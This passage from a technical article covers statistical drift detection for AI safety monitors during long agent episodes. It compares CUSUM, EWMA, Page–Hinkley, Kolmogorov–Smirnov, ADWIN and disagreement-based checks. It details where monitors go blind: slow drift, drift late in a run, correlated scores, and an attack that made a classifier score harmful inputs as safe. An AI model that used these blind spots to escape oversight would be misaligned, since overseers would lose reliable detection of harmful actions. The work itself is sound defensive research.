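where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference sample and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. This distance can register a change of topic, language or persona that leaves the scores alone. That is also its weakness, because movement perpendicular to a linear probe's direction can make the distance large without changing a single score. Leong's detector for changes in the classifiers' internal representations alarmed at the first opportunity in all 120 test streams, regardless of the kind of change. It is sensitive, but its alarm gives no indication of whether the change matters.

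Distances in thousands of dimensions can also mislead. Leong took one classifier's representations of ordinary prompts, each a list of 768 numbers, randomly divided them into groups of 300 and 200, and trained a logistic regression to tell the groups apart. The regression was right 94% of the time on its training data, although the groups didn't differ. On held-out data its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. Comparing the last few hundred activations with a reference sample can produce a false difference in the same way, unless the difference is tested on held-out data.

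A model can also fail when the distance is small. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, tested several detectors on CIFAR-10.1, a set of small images that closely imitates an older set but on which image classifiers do worse. Each detector had 50 unlabelled images and a 10% false-alarm allowance. A relative Mahalanobis distance detected the problem in 4% of trials and a test on the classifier's outputs in 12%, neither noticeably above the false-alarm allowance. On tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, where the images differ more obviously, the same two methods detected the problem in 89% and 87% of trials.

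The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, D3M, detected 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 failures and 99% of those on tissue slides. It uses disagreement between models. D3M draws $K$ alternative versions of the classifier's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and finds the version that disagrees most with the classifier on $m$ new inputs:

$$\tilde\phi = \max_{k \le K}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\}.$$

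Here $\bar y_i$ is the classifier's prediction and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the alternative's. D3M raises an alarm if $\tilde\phi$ is higher than it is on nearly all samples of familiar data. The idea is that models trained alike tend to disagree where the training data no longer determine the answer. D3M rarely raised an alarm on hospital records from later years, where the classifier's performance hardly fell. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data and the correct labels change. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) shows why a disagreement method needs such assumptions, using the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs change harmlessly. Another classifier can fit the old data equally well but disagree about the new data, which causes a false alarm.

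The second monitor can also be a different model. Leong's attack on DeBERTa produced 49 inputs that DeBERTa scored as safe. Comparing its scores with those of Llama Guard 3, which the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of them, and comparing with a third classifier flagged 46. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard comparison in only 6 of 49 cases. Disagreement can therefore reveal a change in meaning that one monitor's scores don't show, provided the other monitor doesn't fail in the same way.

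Two probes on the same model may well fail together. If a conversation moves the activation by $\delta$ along a direction $v$, the difference between the scores of two linear probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ changes by $\delta\,(w_1-w_2)^\top v$. If the weights have the same nonzero component along $v$, this change is zero, so both scores drift but the gap between them stays the same. A second monitor that reads text avoids this problem but takes more compute to run.

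Of the four inputs, only questions with known answers supply labels. With the snapshot method, software can measure $a$ and $b$ separately by putting harmless and harmful requests into a temporary copy of the context. Suppose it tests 20 harmful requests and raises a drift alarm if the monitor flags 12 or fewer. If the monitor still flags 80% of such requests, the test raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. If $b$ has fallen to 50%, the test detects the fall about 87% of the time. Detecting a rise in $a$ from 1% to 5% takes more questions, because even 100 harmless requests would yield only about five flags instead of one.

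It is hard to choose questions that resemble what the monitor will face. They have to concern the subject under discussion, as the factuality experiments showed, and their wording matters too. Ding and colleagues introduced each question by telling the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. A harmful request introduced this way may produce different activations from a harmful action that arises from the task.

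### Compared with what?

Scores from the start of the same episode have the advantage, as a reference sample, of coming from the same user and project. But there are few of them, and whoever writes the first messages can influence what counts as normal. The episode may also have drifted already, as in the coding sessions.

Leong's experiments show that a detector with a small reference can miss drift. In one test, 30% of the stream gradually became harmful. The detector caught this change in 4 of 10 streams when its reference was the first 100 scores of the stream, and in all 10 when its reference was 500 stored benign scores.

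Updating the reference as the episode proceeds makes slow drift harder to detect, because drifted scores enter the reference. Suppose scores rise by 0.01 per step and a detector compares the mean of the last 20 steps with the mean of the 100 before them. The midpoints of the two windows are 60 steps apart, so the means always differ by 0.6, even after 500 steps have moved the scores by 5. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports this kind of effect in agent runs whose tool use or context gradually changed. An anomaly detector's signal peaked and then declined, while a measure with a frozen reference kept growing.

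A frozen benign set avoids contamination and can be as large as the developer likes, but a particular episode may differ from it for harmless reasons. When Leong replaced uniform benign prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and multi-turn chat, the false-alarm rate of a score-based detector rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting its threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. This corrects the average false-alarm rate over the mixture but doesn't make the reference right for an episode that consists entirely of creative writing.

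Even when the reference sample matches the user and subject perfectly, scores can vary with the phase of the work. A coding agent reads files, then edits them, then runs tests. Its monitor's benign scores might average −5 during reading, −3 during editing and −4 during testing, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each phase. If each phase supplies a third of the reference sample, the pooled mean is −4 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.96. Twenty-five steps of ordinary reading would then average −5, which is more than five standard errors below the pooled mean in a test that treats the steps as independent. Every long stretch of reading would set off the drift detector. Real drift that raised the reading scores by 1 would look normal, because it would bring their average to the pooled mean.

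Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this effect in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to control something by trial and error. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, they introduced faults into a simulated moon landing and tested how well the scores from eight detectors separated steps after a fault from normal ones. To check for the effect of phase, they also took landings with no fault, labelled the steps after the usual fault time as "faulty", and evaluated the detectors on those labels. A detector unaffected by phase should get an AUROC of about 0.5. One based on cumulative sums got 0.637, Mahalanobis distance got 0.661, and a measure of how fast nearby trajectories diverge got 0.812. On real faults, that last detector had an AUROC of 0.901, but this dropped to 0.539 when they compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free landing.

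Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the check to 15 detectors and six control tasks. Eight of the 15 "detected" a change in runs where nothing had gone wrong. The researchers' remedy is to give each time step $t$ its own normal range, estimated from clean runs, and to score a statistic $x_t$ by

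$$z_t = \frac{|x_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

For their own detector, this shortened the average delay by about 16 steps compared with a single range for the whole run.

Step numbers are a poor guide to phase in agent work, because one agent may start testing at action 20 and another at action 200. It would be more natural to match by type of tool call, so that file reads are compared with file reads and test runs with test runs, although more categories leave less reference data for each. Matching also hides changes in the mix of activities, so a detector that matches by phase needs a separate check on how much time the agent spends in each phase. These are still only suggestions based on control tasks, because no published study appears to have measured how a safety probe's scores vary with the phase of a coding agent's work.

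### How much a step adds

Suppose the phases are perfectly matched. Successive scores will still be similar, because they concern the same file, the same argument or the same paragraph. The simplest model of this, a first-order autoregression, is

$$s_t-\mu = \rho\,(s_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring scores and the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent. Scores $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of a single score, the variance of the mean of $n$ scores is

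$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For estimating the mean, then, $n$ correlated scores are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho=0.9$, that is $n/19$, so 200 steps are worth about ten or eleven. A standard test that ignores this, and should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, would raise one about 65% of the time.

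The monitor may create some of the correlation. An exponential moving average with $\alpha=0.1$ turns independent scores into a series with a correlation of $\rho=0.9$ between neighbours. A rolling mean over ten steps produces the same correlation between neighbours, but its correlation disappears after ten steps, and $n$ values count as about $n/10$ independent ones. The correlation between neighbours therefore isn't enough to determine the effective sample size, and a developer also has to examine correlations at longer gaps, particularly for a recurrent probe.

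One remedy is to average the scores within blocks of steps and treat the averages as the observations. The blocks need to be long. With $\rho=0.9$, the means of neighbouring 25-step blocks still have a correlation of 0.25, and blocks of 100 steps reduce it to 0.05. Mittag and colleagues used blocks to test significance. For each faulty run and its fault-free twin, they repeatedly and randomly swapped the labels "faulty" and "clean" in whole 25-step blocks, which preserved the correlation inside each block. They then checked how often the swapped labels separated the scores as well as the real labels did.

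A simpler method is thinning, which keeps one step in every $k$ and ignores the rest. With $\rho=0.9$, keeping every 22nd step reduces the correlation to 0.1 but leaves only nine observations from 200 steps. Leong suggests sampling at the boundaries between sessions, which is sensible for a service with thousands of users but doesn't help within a single episode.

Whitening keeps every step and subtracts what the previous one already predicted:

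$$e_t = s_t-\left[\mu+\rho\,(s_{t-1}-\mu)\right].$$

If the model is right, these prediction errors are independent, but using them does not recover the lost information. When the mean score rises by $\Delta$ and stays there, the first error rises by $\Delta$, but every later one rises by only $(1-\rho)\Delta$, because the higher previous score raises the prediction by $\rho\Delta$. The errors have standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so with $\rho=0.9$ a lasting shift of one full $\sigma$ raises each later error by only 0.23 of its standard deviation. It therefore takes about 170 steps for their average to lie three standard errors from zero, compared with nine if the scores were independent.

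A better prediction can still help. Mittag and colleagues predicted the next state of the controlled system from both its current state and the action just taken. Adding the action improved the AUROC by only 0.010 but shortened the detection delay by about six steps. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to predict the next score from the last one and the type of tool call, so that a jump in scores after the agent switches from reading to testing would not produce a large prediction error. If the prediction model is wrong, its errors will be correlated again. Fitting the model on the episode being monitored would let it learn the drift as normal.

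### Exchangeable steps and exchangeable episodes

Many of the tests used for drift assume that observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but steps in an episode generally aren't, even when nothing is wrong. In the autoregression above, the scores −4, −4, −4, −2, −2, −2 are much more likely than −4, −2, −4, −2, −4, −2, although both sequences contain the same values and neither involves drift. A test of exchangeability can therefore correctly reject it even when the monitor's performance has not declined.

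Whole episodes are a more plausible unit. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a system that stops conversations in which a user is trying to get round a model's safeguards. Its guarantee requires conversations to be exchangeable with one another but doesn't require this of the turns within them. If a developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and lets each one adapt from turn to turn, the conversations are exchangeable even though the turns are not. Zhang and colleagues calibrate on malicious conversations, which lets them limit the share of attacks that get through. To limit false drift alarms, a developer would calibrate on benign episodes in which the monitor is known to work.

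The developer runs the drift detector over each complete benign episode and records the highest value, $M_i$, that its statistic reaches. $M_i$ already reflects the effects of phases, correlation and repeated looks, so the developer doesn't have to model them. If a new benign episode is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration episodes, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, apart from ties. With 99 calibration episodes and the threshold set at the highest of their maxima, the risk of any alarm during the new episode is at most 1%. If the detector uses a normal range $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ for each position, the developer must estimate those ranges from a separate set of episodes, because estimating them from the calibration episodes would treat those episodes differently from the new one.

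The sample size is therefore the number of episodes, however many thousands of steps each contains. Leong set thresholds similarly, from the highest values in 50 benign streams, and found false-alarm rates from 2.0% to 9.5% for the four classifiers. With only 50 streams, a threshold at the 97th percentile depends on the top two or three. Leong's streams were also sequences of separate prompts, many of them reused, so they don't test how well the method works on real conversations.

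The 1% false-alarm limit is an average over all kinds of episode in the calibration set, so one kind of work can have many more false alarms than another. Benign episodes that drift far also raise the threshold, which makes the detector slower to respond to drift that matters. If the longest calibration episode has 1,000 steps, the limit is not guaranteed to hold at step 5,000, because the maximum can only grow as an episode continues.

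## Cumulative sums, moving averages and sliding windows

Calibrating on whole episodes works with any running statistic, so the developer still has to choose one. The oldest candidates come from factories, where inspectors wanted to detect quickly when a machine slipped out of adjustment, without stopping the line for every unlucky batch. Every such method trades off the average run length, which is the expected number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed, against the detection delay, which is the number of steps between a change and the alarm.

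Unless stated otherwise, a step below is one agent action, and the input is the monitor's score $s_t$, standardised with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the calibration data: $z_t = (s_t-\mu)/\sigma$.

### Page's cumulative sum

A Shewhart chart, the simplest kind, looks only at the current score and alarms if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, such a chart needs 44 steps on average to notice a lasting shift of one standard deviation. No single score looks odd after a shift that small, but a long run of slightly high scores is strong evidence. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is

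$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

and the detector alarms when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. With an allowance of $k=0.5$, the scores 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −1.6 and 1.1 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0 and 0.6. While scores behave as they did at calibration, each step lowers the sum by $k$ on average, and it keeps returning to zero. If their mean rises by more than $k$, the sum climbs until it crosses $h$.

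The detector stores one number and updates it with a few additions. It also gives a rough estimate of when the change began. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best estimate is the step after the sum was last zero. In an agent run, a reviewer can use this estimate to decide which actions to recheck.

This version detects only rises. Detecting a fall, which is more dangerous for a monitor, requires a second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed. A fall makes the upward sum take longer to raise an alarm. In one of Bourazas's examples, a fall of a quarter of a standard deviation lengthens the wait from 200 steps to about 970.

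The rule looks improvised, but it follows from a likelihood ratio. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of scores before the change and $f_1$ the distribution after it. The evidence that a change happened just before step $j$ is the sum of $\log\left(f_1(z_i)/f_0(z_i)\right)$ from step $j$ to the present. Nobody knows $j$, so the detector takes the largest such sum over all possible starting points. Page's recursion computes exactly this, because whenever the running total goes negative, a later starting point must do better, and the sum can begin again from zero. For normal scores whose mean rises from 0 to $\delta$,

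$$\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \delta\left(z-\frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

so the right allowance is half the shift that the developer wants to catch.

Gary Lorden framed the question of whether anything could do better. Suppose the last normal step is $\nu$ and the detector stops at step $T$. Lorden's criterion is the average delay in the worst case, over both the time of the change and the scores that came before it:

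$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[(T-\nu)^+ \mid z_1,\dots,z_\nu\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\infty[T]\ge\gamma .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest acceptable average run length. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that the CUSUM approaches the best possible value as $\gamma$ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) builds on that result and compares the CUSUM with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting points instead of taking the largest. Shiryaev–Roberts tends to respond faster when the change comes after a very long quiet period, while the CUSUM does better with changes at the start.

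Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, state the best achievable delay for large $\gamma$:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)=\mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the denominator is the average evidence gained per step after the change. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations it is $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. The delay grows only logarithmically with the required average time between false alarms, because evidence accumulates steadily after a real change, while the chance of accumulating it without a change shrinks exponentially with the amount required.

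The optimality result assumes independent scores and known distributions. In a live episode nobody knows $f_1$, and $f_0$ may not be normal. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found that when normality fails, a standard CUSUM's true run length can be well above or below the intended one. A CUSUM designed to detect changes in the mean also reacts to changes in spread. In Bourazas's example, doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean cuts the wait for an alarm from 200 steps to about 15. Such an alarm may still be useful to a developer, since a wider spread puts more safe scores above the locked threshold, but it does not show that the mean has risen.

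### The worked example: 2,000 independent steps

Suppose an episode has 2,000 steps, the standardised scores are independent and normal, and the developer wants to catch an upward shift of one standard deviation, so $k=0.5$. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average run length that David Siegmund derived:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)}-2k(h+1.166)-1}{2k^2}.$$

At $h=5$, the average run length before a false alarm is about 940 steps; a table published by the software company SAS lists 931. False alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, so the chance of at least one in a 2000-step episode is about $1-e^{-2000/940}$, or 88%. Even if the average run length equaled the length of the episode, the chance would be 63%.

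Raising the threshold to about 10.3 lengthens the average run to roughly 190,000 steps and cuts that chance to about 1%. The mean delay for a one-standard-deviation shift rises from about 10 steps to 21. Each extra unit of threshold multiplies the run length by about 2.7 and adds only two steps of delay. The delay formula gives 14 and 24 steps for the two thresholds, so it overestimates both delays by a few steps but correctly predicts the increase of between 10 and 11 steps.

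Replacing $k$ with $k-\delta$ in Siegmund's formula gives the delay for other shifts. The last column of the table is for the monitor in the first section, which had standard normal safe scores and a locked threshold of 1.645.

| Upward shift (standard deviations) | Mean steps to alarm, $h=5$ | Mean steps to alarm, $h=10.3$ | Monitor's false-positive rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 931 | about 190,000 | 5% |
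| 0.25 | 142 | about 2,400 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 38 | about 130 | 13% |
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 26% |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 64% |

In this simple model, at least, the shifts that take longest to detect do the least damage. If the developer does care about a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, an allowance of 0.125 and a threshold of about 34 detect it in about 250 steps instead of 2,400, with the same 1% false-alarm chance. However, a shift of one standard deviation then takes 39 steps to detect instead of 21.

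Watching for falls as well doubles the rate of false alarms. Raising both thresholds to 11.0 brings the chance of a false alarm back to 1% and adds less than two steps of delay.

The allowance shouldn't be zero in a long episode. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses $k=0$ in its main experiments, where a CUSUM tracks a language model's uncertainty about each next token to detect attack text appended to a single prompt. With no allowance, nothing pulls the sum down between alarms, and the run length grows only as the square of the threshold. Matching the run length of 190,000 would take a threshold of about 436, and detecting a one-standard-deviation shift would then take about 436 steps. This isn't a flaw in the paper's design, because its thresholds were tuned to sort whole prompts into attacks and ordinary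 requests.

A CUSUM on raw scores will also flag harmful actions as drift. Suppose harmful actions score six standard deviations above routine ones. Each adds 5.5 to the sum, so two in a row reach 11 and set off the drift detector even though the monitor is working correctly. Capping every standardised score at 3 before adding it would raise the number needed to five in a row, but a longer run of harmful actions would still be flagged as drift.

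### Page–Hinkley: the episode as its own baseline

The worked example takes the calibration mean as given. If ordinary scores differ from user to user, a developer may prefer to compare each score with the episode's own average so far. The Page–Hinkley test does this by replacing the fixed mean with a running one:

$$P_t = \max\left(0,\; P_{t-1} + z_t - \bar z_t - k\right), \qquad \bar z_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i ,$$

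with an alarm when $P_t$ exceeds $h$. Textbooks usually write it as the gap between a cumulative sum and the lowest value that sum has reached, which comes to the same thing. It stores the running mean, the number of steps and $P_t$. It works best on an abrupt shift after a long stable stretch.

The running mean gradually absorbs the shift. If scores rise by one standard deviation after $\nu$ steps, then $n$ steps later the gap between the new scores and the running mean has shrunk to $\nu/(\nu+n)$ standard deviations. With $k=0.5$, the gap is smaller than the allowance once $n$ exceeds $\nu$, and the sum then falls. Ignoring noise, the sum peaks at about $0.19\,\nu$. After a change at step 20 the peak is 3.9, below even the threshold of 5, and the sum can reach 10.3 only if more than 50 steps of normal behaviour precede the change. If the sum hasn't crossed the threshold by the time it peaks,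 more data make an alarm less likely. The test therefore does badly on early changes, and it can't detect that an episode began in an abnormal state, as the coding sessions in *CONTEXTECHO* seem to have done.

### Exponentially weighted moving averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart applies the running average from the first section to the standardised scores, $E_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$. Like the CUSUM, it stores a single number. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of $E_t$ settles at $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$, and the detector alarms when $E_t$ is more than $L$ of these standard deviations from zero. An alarm in either direction means recent scores are no longer centred where they were at calibration.

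After a lasting shift of $\delta$, the mean of $E_t$ levels off at $\delta$, whereas the CUSUM can keep growing. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $L=4$, the alarm limit is 0.92. A shift of one standard deviation brings the mean past this limit in about 24 steps, but after a shift of half a standard deviation the mean stays below it, so an alarm occurs only if noise pushes $E_t$ over the limit. With $\alpha=0.02$ the limit drops to 0.40, and the mean crosses it after about 80 steps for the smaller shift and about 25 for the larger one. A small $\alpha$ therefore suits small, lasting shifts, and a large $\alpha$ suits big jumps. Shifts that soon reverse are hard to detect with any setting that averages over many steps.

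Siegmund's formula doesn't apply to this chart, so the developer has to find $L$ numerically. The R package documented in *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) computes run lengths for EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts, including when the mean drifts gradually, but only for independent normal data.

### The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

All the detectors so far look for a change in the mean. A monitor's safe scores could instead split into a high cluster and a low one with the same average. To catch changes of any shape, a detector can keep the last $w$ scores and compare their whole distribution with that of $m$ reference scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions,

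$$D_t=\sup_x\left|\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)-\hat F_{t}(x)\right|,$$

where $\hat F_t(x)$ is the share of scores in the window at or below $x$. For a single test with false-alarm probability $a$, the usual large-sample limit is

$$D_t > \sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac a2}\;\sqrt{\frac{w+m}{wm}} .$$

With a window of 50 scores and a reference of 500, the alarm threshold at the 5% level is a gap of 0.20. A 2,000-step episode contains 1,951 such windows, and sharing a 1% false-alarm allowance equally among them raises the threshold to 0.38. A one-standard-deviation shift separates two normal distributions by 0.383 at the widest point, so even a window filled with shifted scores would exceed the threshold only about half the time. Equal sharing is too cautious because neighbouring windows have 49 scores in common, and a threshold set from complete benign episodes would be lower. The test's generality also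 makes it slower than the CUSUM at detecting a plain shift in the mean.

Memory use grows with the size of the window and the reference. Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014), in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, identify the overhead of keeping the scores in a balanced search tree as the major drawback of an earlier two-window version. This overhead matters for streams of millions of records, but it hardly matters for a few hundred numbers stored alongside a large language model.

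Its insensitivity to the tails is a bigger problem here, because the locked threshold sits in the upper tail of the safe scores. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of safe actions at calibration and 5% after a drift that affects only high scores. The false-alarm rate has risen fivefold, but the two distributions differ by only 0.04. With 500 reference scores, the strict limit above never falls below 0.11, however long the window. Even with an unlimited reference, the window would need about 4,000 steps to show the change. A CUSUM on the flags adds $\log 5\approx1.61$ for every flagged action and subtracts 0.041 for every unflagged one. By the delay formula, it would detect the change in about 300 steps at a run length of 190,000. Neither test shows whether the extra flags are false.

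### ADWIN

A fixed window misses small changes if it is short and mixes old data with new if it is long. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, adjusts the window's length to the data. The window $W$ grows by one score at each step. The detector then checks splits of $W$ into an older part of $n_0$ scores and a newer part of $n_1$. If the two means differ by too much for any split, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

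The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent values between 0 and 1 whatever their distribution. With $1/m = 1/n_0+1/n_1$, it is

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}} ,$$

where $\delta$ now stands for the allowed false-alarm probability. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors, gives a more cautious rule that requires twice this gap. To save memory, practical versions store summaries of blocks that get larger with age, so the storage grows only with the logarithm of the window, and they test only the splits between blocks.

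ADWIN's guarantee holds for every distribution, so its threshold $\epsilon$ is larger than any particular distribution requires. With 200 older scores, 50 newer ones and $\delta=0.002$ (the default in the Menelaus software library), $\epsilon$ is 0.41. If a probe's probabilities averaged 0.05 on safe actions, the average of the newer scores would have to rise to about 0.46 before ADWIN responded. Later versions use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. Pears and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this gave much shorter delays.

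The scale of the input also affects how many steps the test needs. In the log-file example, the scores fell from around −3 to around −6. This is a large change in the logit, but the probability fell only from 0.047 to 0.002. The Hoeffding version would need more than 8,000 steps on each side of the change to detect it from the probabilities. If the developer clipped the logits to between −8 and 8 and rescaled them to the unit interval, the test would need about 400 steps on each side.

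The parameter $\delta$ also does not limit false alarms over an episode. The original guarantee applies to each step separately, and adding up 0.002 over 2,000 steps gives 4, which is not a useful bound on a probability. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) sets the limits so that, with probability at least $1-2/T$, the detector makes no false cut in $T$ steps. For 2,000 steps, the risk of a false cut is then at most 0.1%, but the allowed error in the mean of 50 scores becomes ±0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

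ADWIN works best when the mean changes abruptly and by a large amount after a long stable period, and the developer can't predict the size of the change. It discards older data after detecting a change because it was designed for models that retrain on recent data. A monitor with a locked threshold doesn't retrain. Once ADWIN has discarded the calibrated scores, the drifted scores become its baseline and it stops raising alarms, even though the threshold is still just as wrong.

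### When the scores are correlated

Correlation between steps makes all these figures less accurate, especially at the strict thresholds that long episodes need. Bourazas considers a CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=3.5$, which has an average run length of 200 on independent data. When neighbouring scores have a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, the average run length falls to 38.

Raising the threshold helps much less than it did before. The run length grows roughly as $e^{2kh}$ for independent scores, but for first-order autoregressive scores as

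$$\exp\!\left(2kh\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\right).$$

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10.3 therefore multiplies the average run length before a false alarm by about 200 when $\rho=0$, but by only six or seven when $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=0.5$, the threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm chance in the worked example gives an average run of a few hundred steps, so a false alarm within 2,000 steps is almost certain.

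Running the CUSUM on whitened scores avoids this if the prediction model is right, but whitening also removes much of a lasting shift. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes a high chance of an alarm on the first observation after the change and a much lower chance afterwards. *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) calls this forecast recovery. In the worked example, with the false-alarm chance held at 1% and the allowance retuned to the smaller shift, Siegmund's formula gives a mean delay for a one-standard-deviation shift of about 55 steps when $\rho=0.5$ and about 270 when $\rho=0.9$, up from 21.

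Moving averages may fare a little better. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found the EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts quite robust to correlation. But *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) found that correlation can significantly change the run lengths of both charts, so a developer can't take the limits from tables that assume independent data.

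Alshaalan and Rodrigues run a CUSUM inside a single language-model context, and they say that the strong dependence between tokens means their detector doesn't inherit the optimality guarantees. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also run a CUSUM within a single context, to judge when a model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning. They cite a theorem that CUSUM-type detectors still eventually find a shift in the mean under mild dependence, but the theorem doesn't cover how many false alarms come first. Neither detector checks whether a safety monitor has stopped working.

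### Slow drift, late drift and short episodes

The optimality results concern a change that happens all at once. According to Han and Tsung, most standard charts are built for constant shifts, although changes that vary over time are common in autocorrelated processes. If scores rise by 0.001 standard deviations per step, the shift is smaller than an allowance of 0.5 for the first 500 steps, so the sum still tends to fall. At a threshold of 10.3, the alarm typically comes between steps 500 and 650. Before the alarm, the false-positive rate of the monitor in the table has already risen from 5% to about 13% or more.

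Sliding windows are even worse at detecting slow drift if their reference moves, because the reference drifts along with the scores. To address this, SeqDrift2, a detector by Pears and colleagues, keeps a random sample of all scores since the last alarm, with old and new scores equally likely to be kept. The sample differs more from the latest scores than a moving reference would, which made the detector more sensitive to slow change.

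Drift that starts near the end of an episode may leave too little time for any method to detect it. With a mean delay of 21 steps, a shift that begins 15 steps before the agent finishes will usually go unnoticed. At $\rho=0.9$ and a delay of about 270 steps, the same is true of most shifts in the last eighth of a 2,000-step run and nearly all shifts in a 200-step run. For independent scores and a given average run length, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM, so to detect drift sooner the developer has to tolerate more false alarms or find an input that changes more sharply. A check of the finished transcript may still find the drift, but only after the agent has acted.

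Short episodes have the opposite problem, because a detector that learns its baseline from the episode needs time at the start. Suppose the developer estimates the mean from the first 50 scores and then runs the CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=10.3$. If the scores are independent, the estimate will typically be off by 0.14 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, normal scores look slightly high, and the chance of a false alarm in 2,000 steps rises from 1% to about 13%. With $\rho=0.9$, the typical error is 0.56, which is larger than the allowance $k$, so an estimate that is too low by that much makes the sum climb steadily even without drift.

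A detector that waits longer before testing gets a better baseline, but it can't detect drift in the meantime, and any drift during the wait becomes part of the baseline. A 50-score window gives its first result at step 50. Under the Hoeffding limit with $\delta=0.002$, ADWIN needs at least 22 scores in its window before it can respond even to a jump from 0 to 1 in the probe's output, and Menelaus by default tests only once every 32 new scores. SeqDrift2 works in blocks of 200, so an agent run of 200 actions would end before SeqDrift2 had two blocks to compare.

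Counting tokens instead of actions gives more steps, but the steps are more alike, so the benefit is smaller than the count suggests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues avoid waiting for a baseline by taking it from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions, which the model processes before the user's first word. For a safety probe, stored scores from benign episodes are also available at step 1. If they don't match the episode's ordinary level, however, they introduce a constant offset that lasts for the whole run, as a poor warm-up estimate does.

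## Betting tests that stay valid at every step

To set a CUSUM's threshold, a developer has to know how scores are distributed when there is no drift. An ordinary significance test can avoid this when there are many independent scores, because their average is roughly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each one. But the test limits false alarms only if the developer runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A drift detector would run it after every step and stop at the first alarm, so that limit would not hold.

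Suppose a monitor scores each agent action, the scores are independent, and there is no drift. After each action, a two-sided test at the 5% level compares the average score so far with the calibration mean. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% by the 5th action, 37% by the 100th and 53% by the 1,000th, and it approaches 100% as the episode continues.

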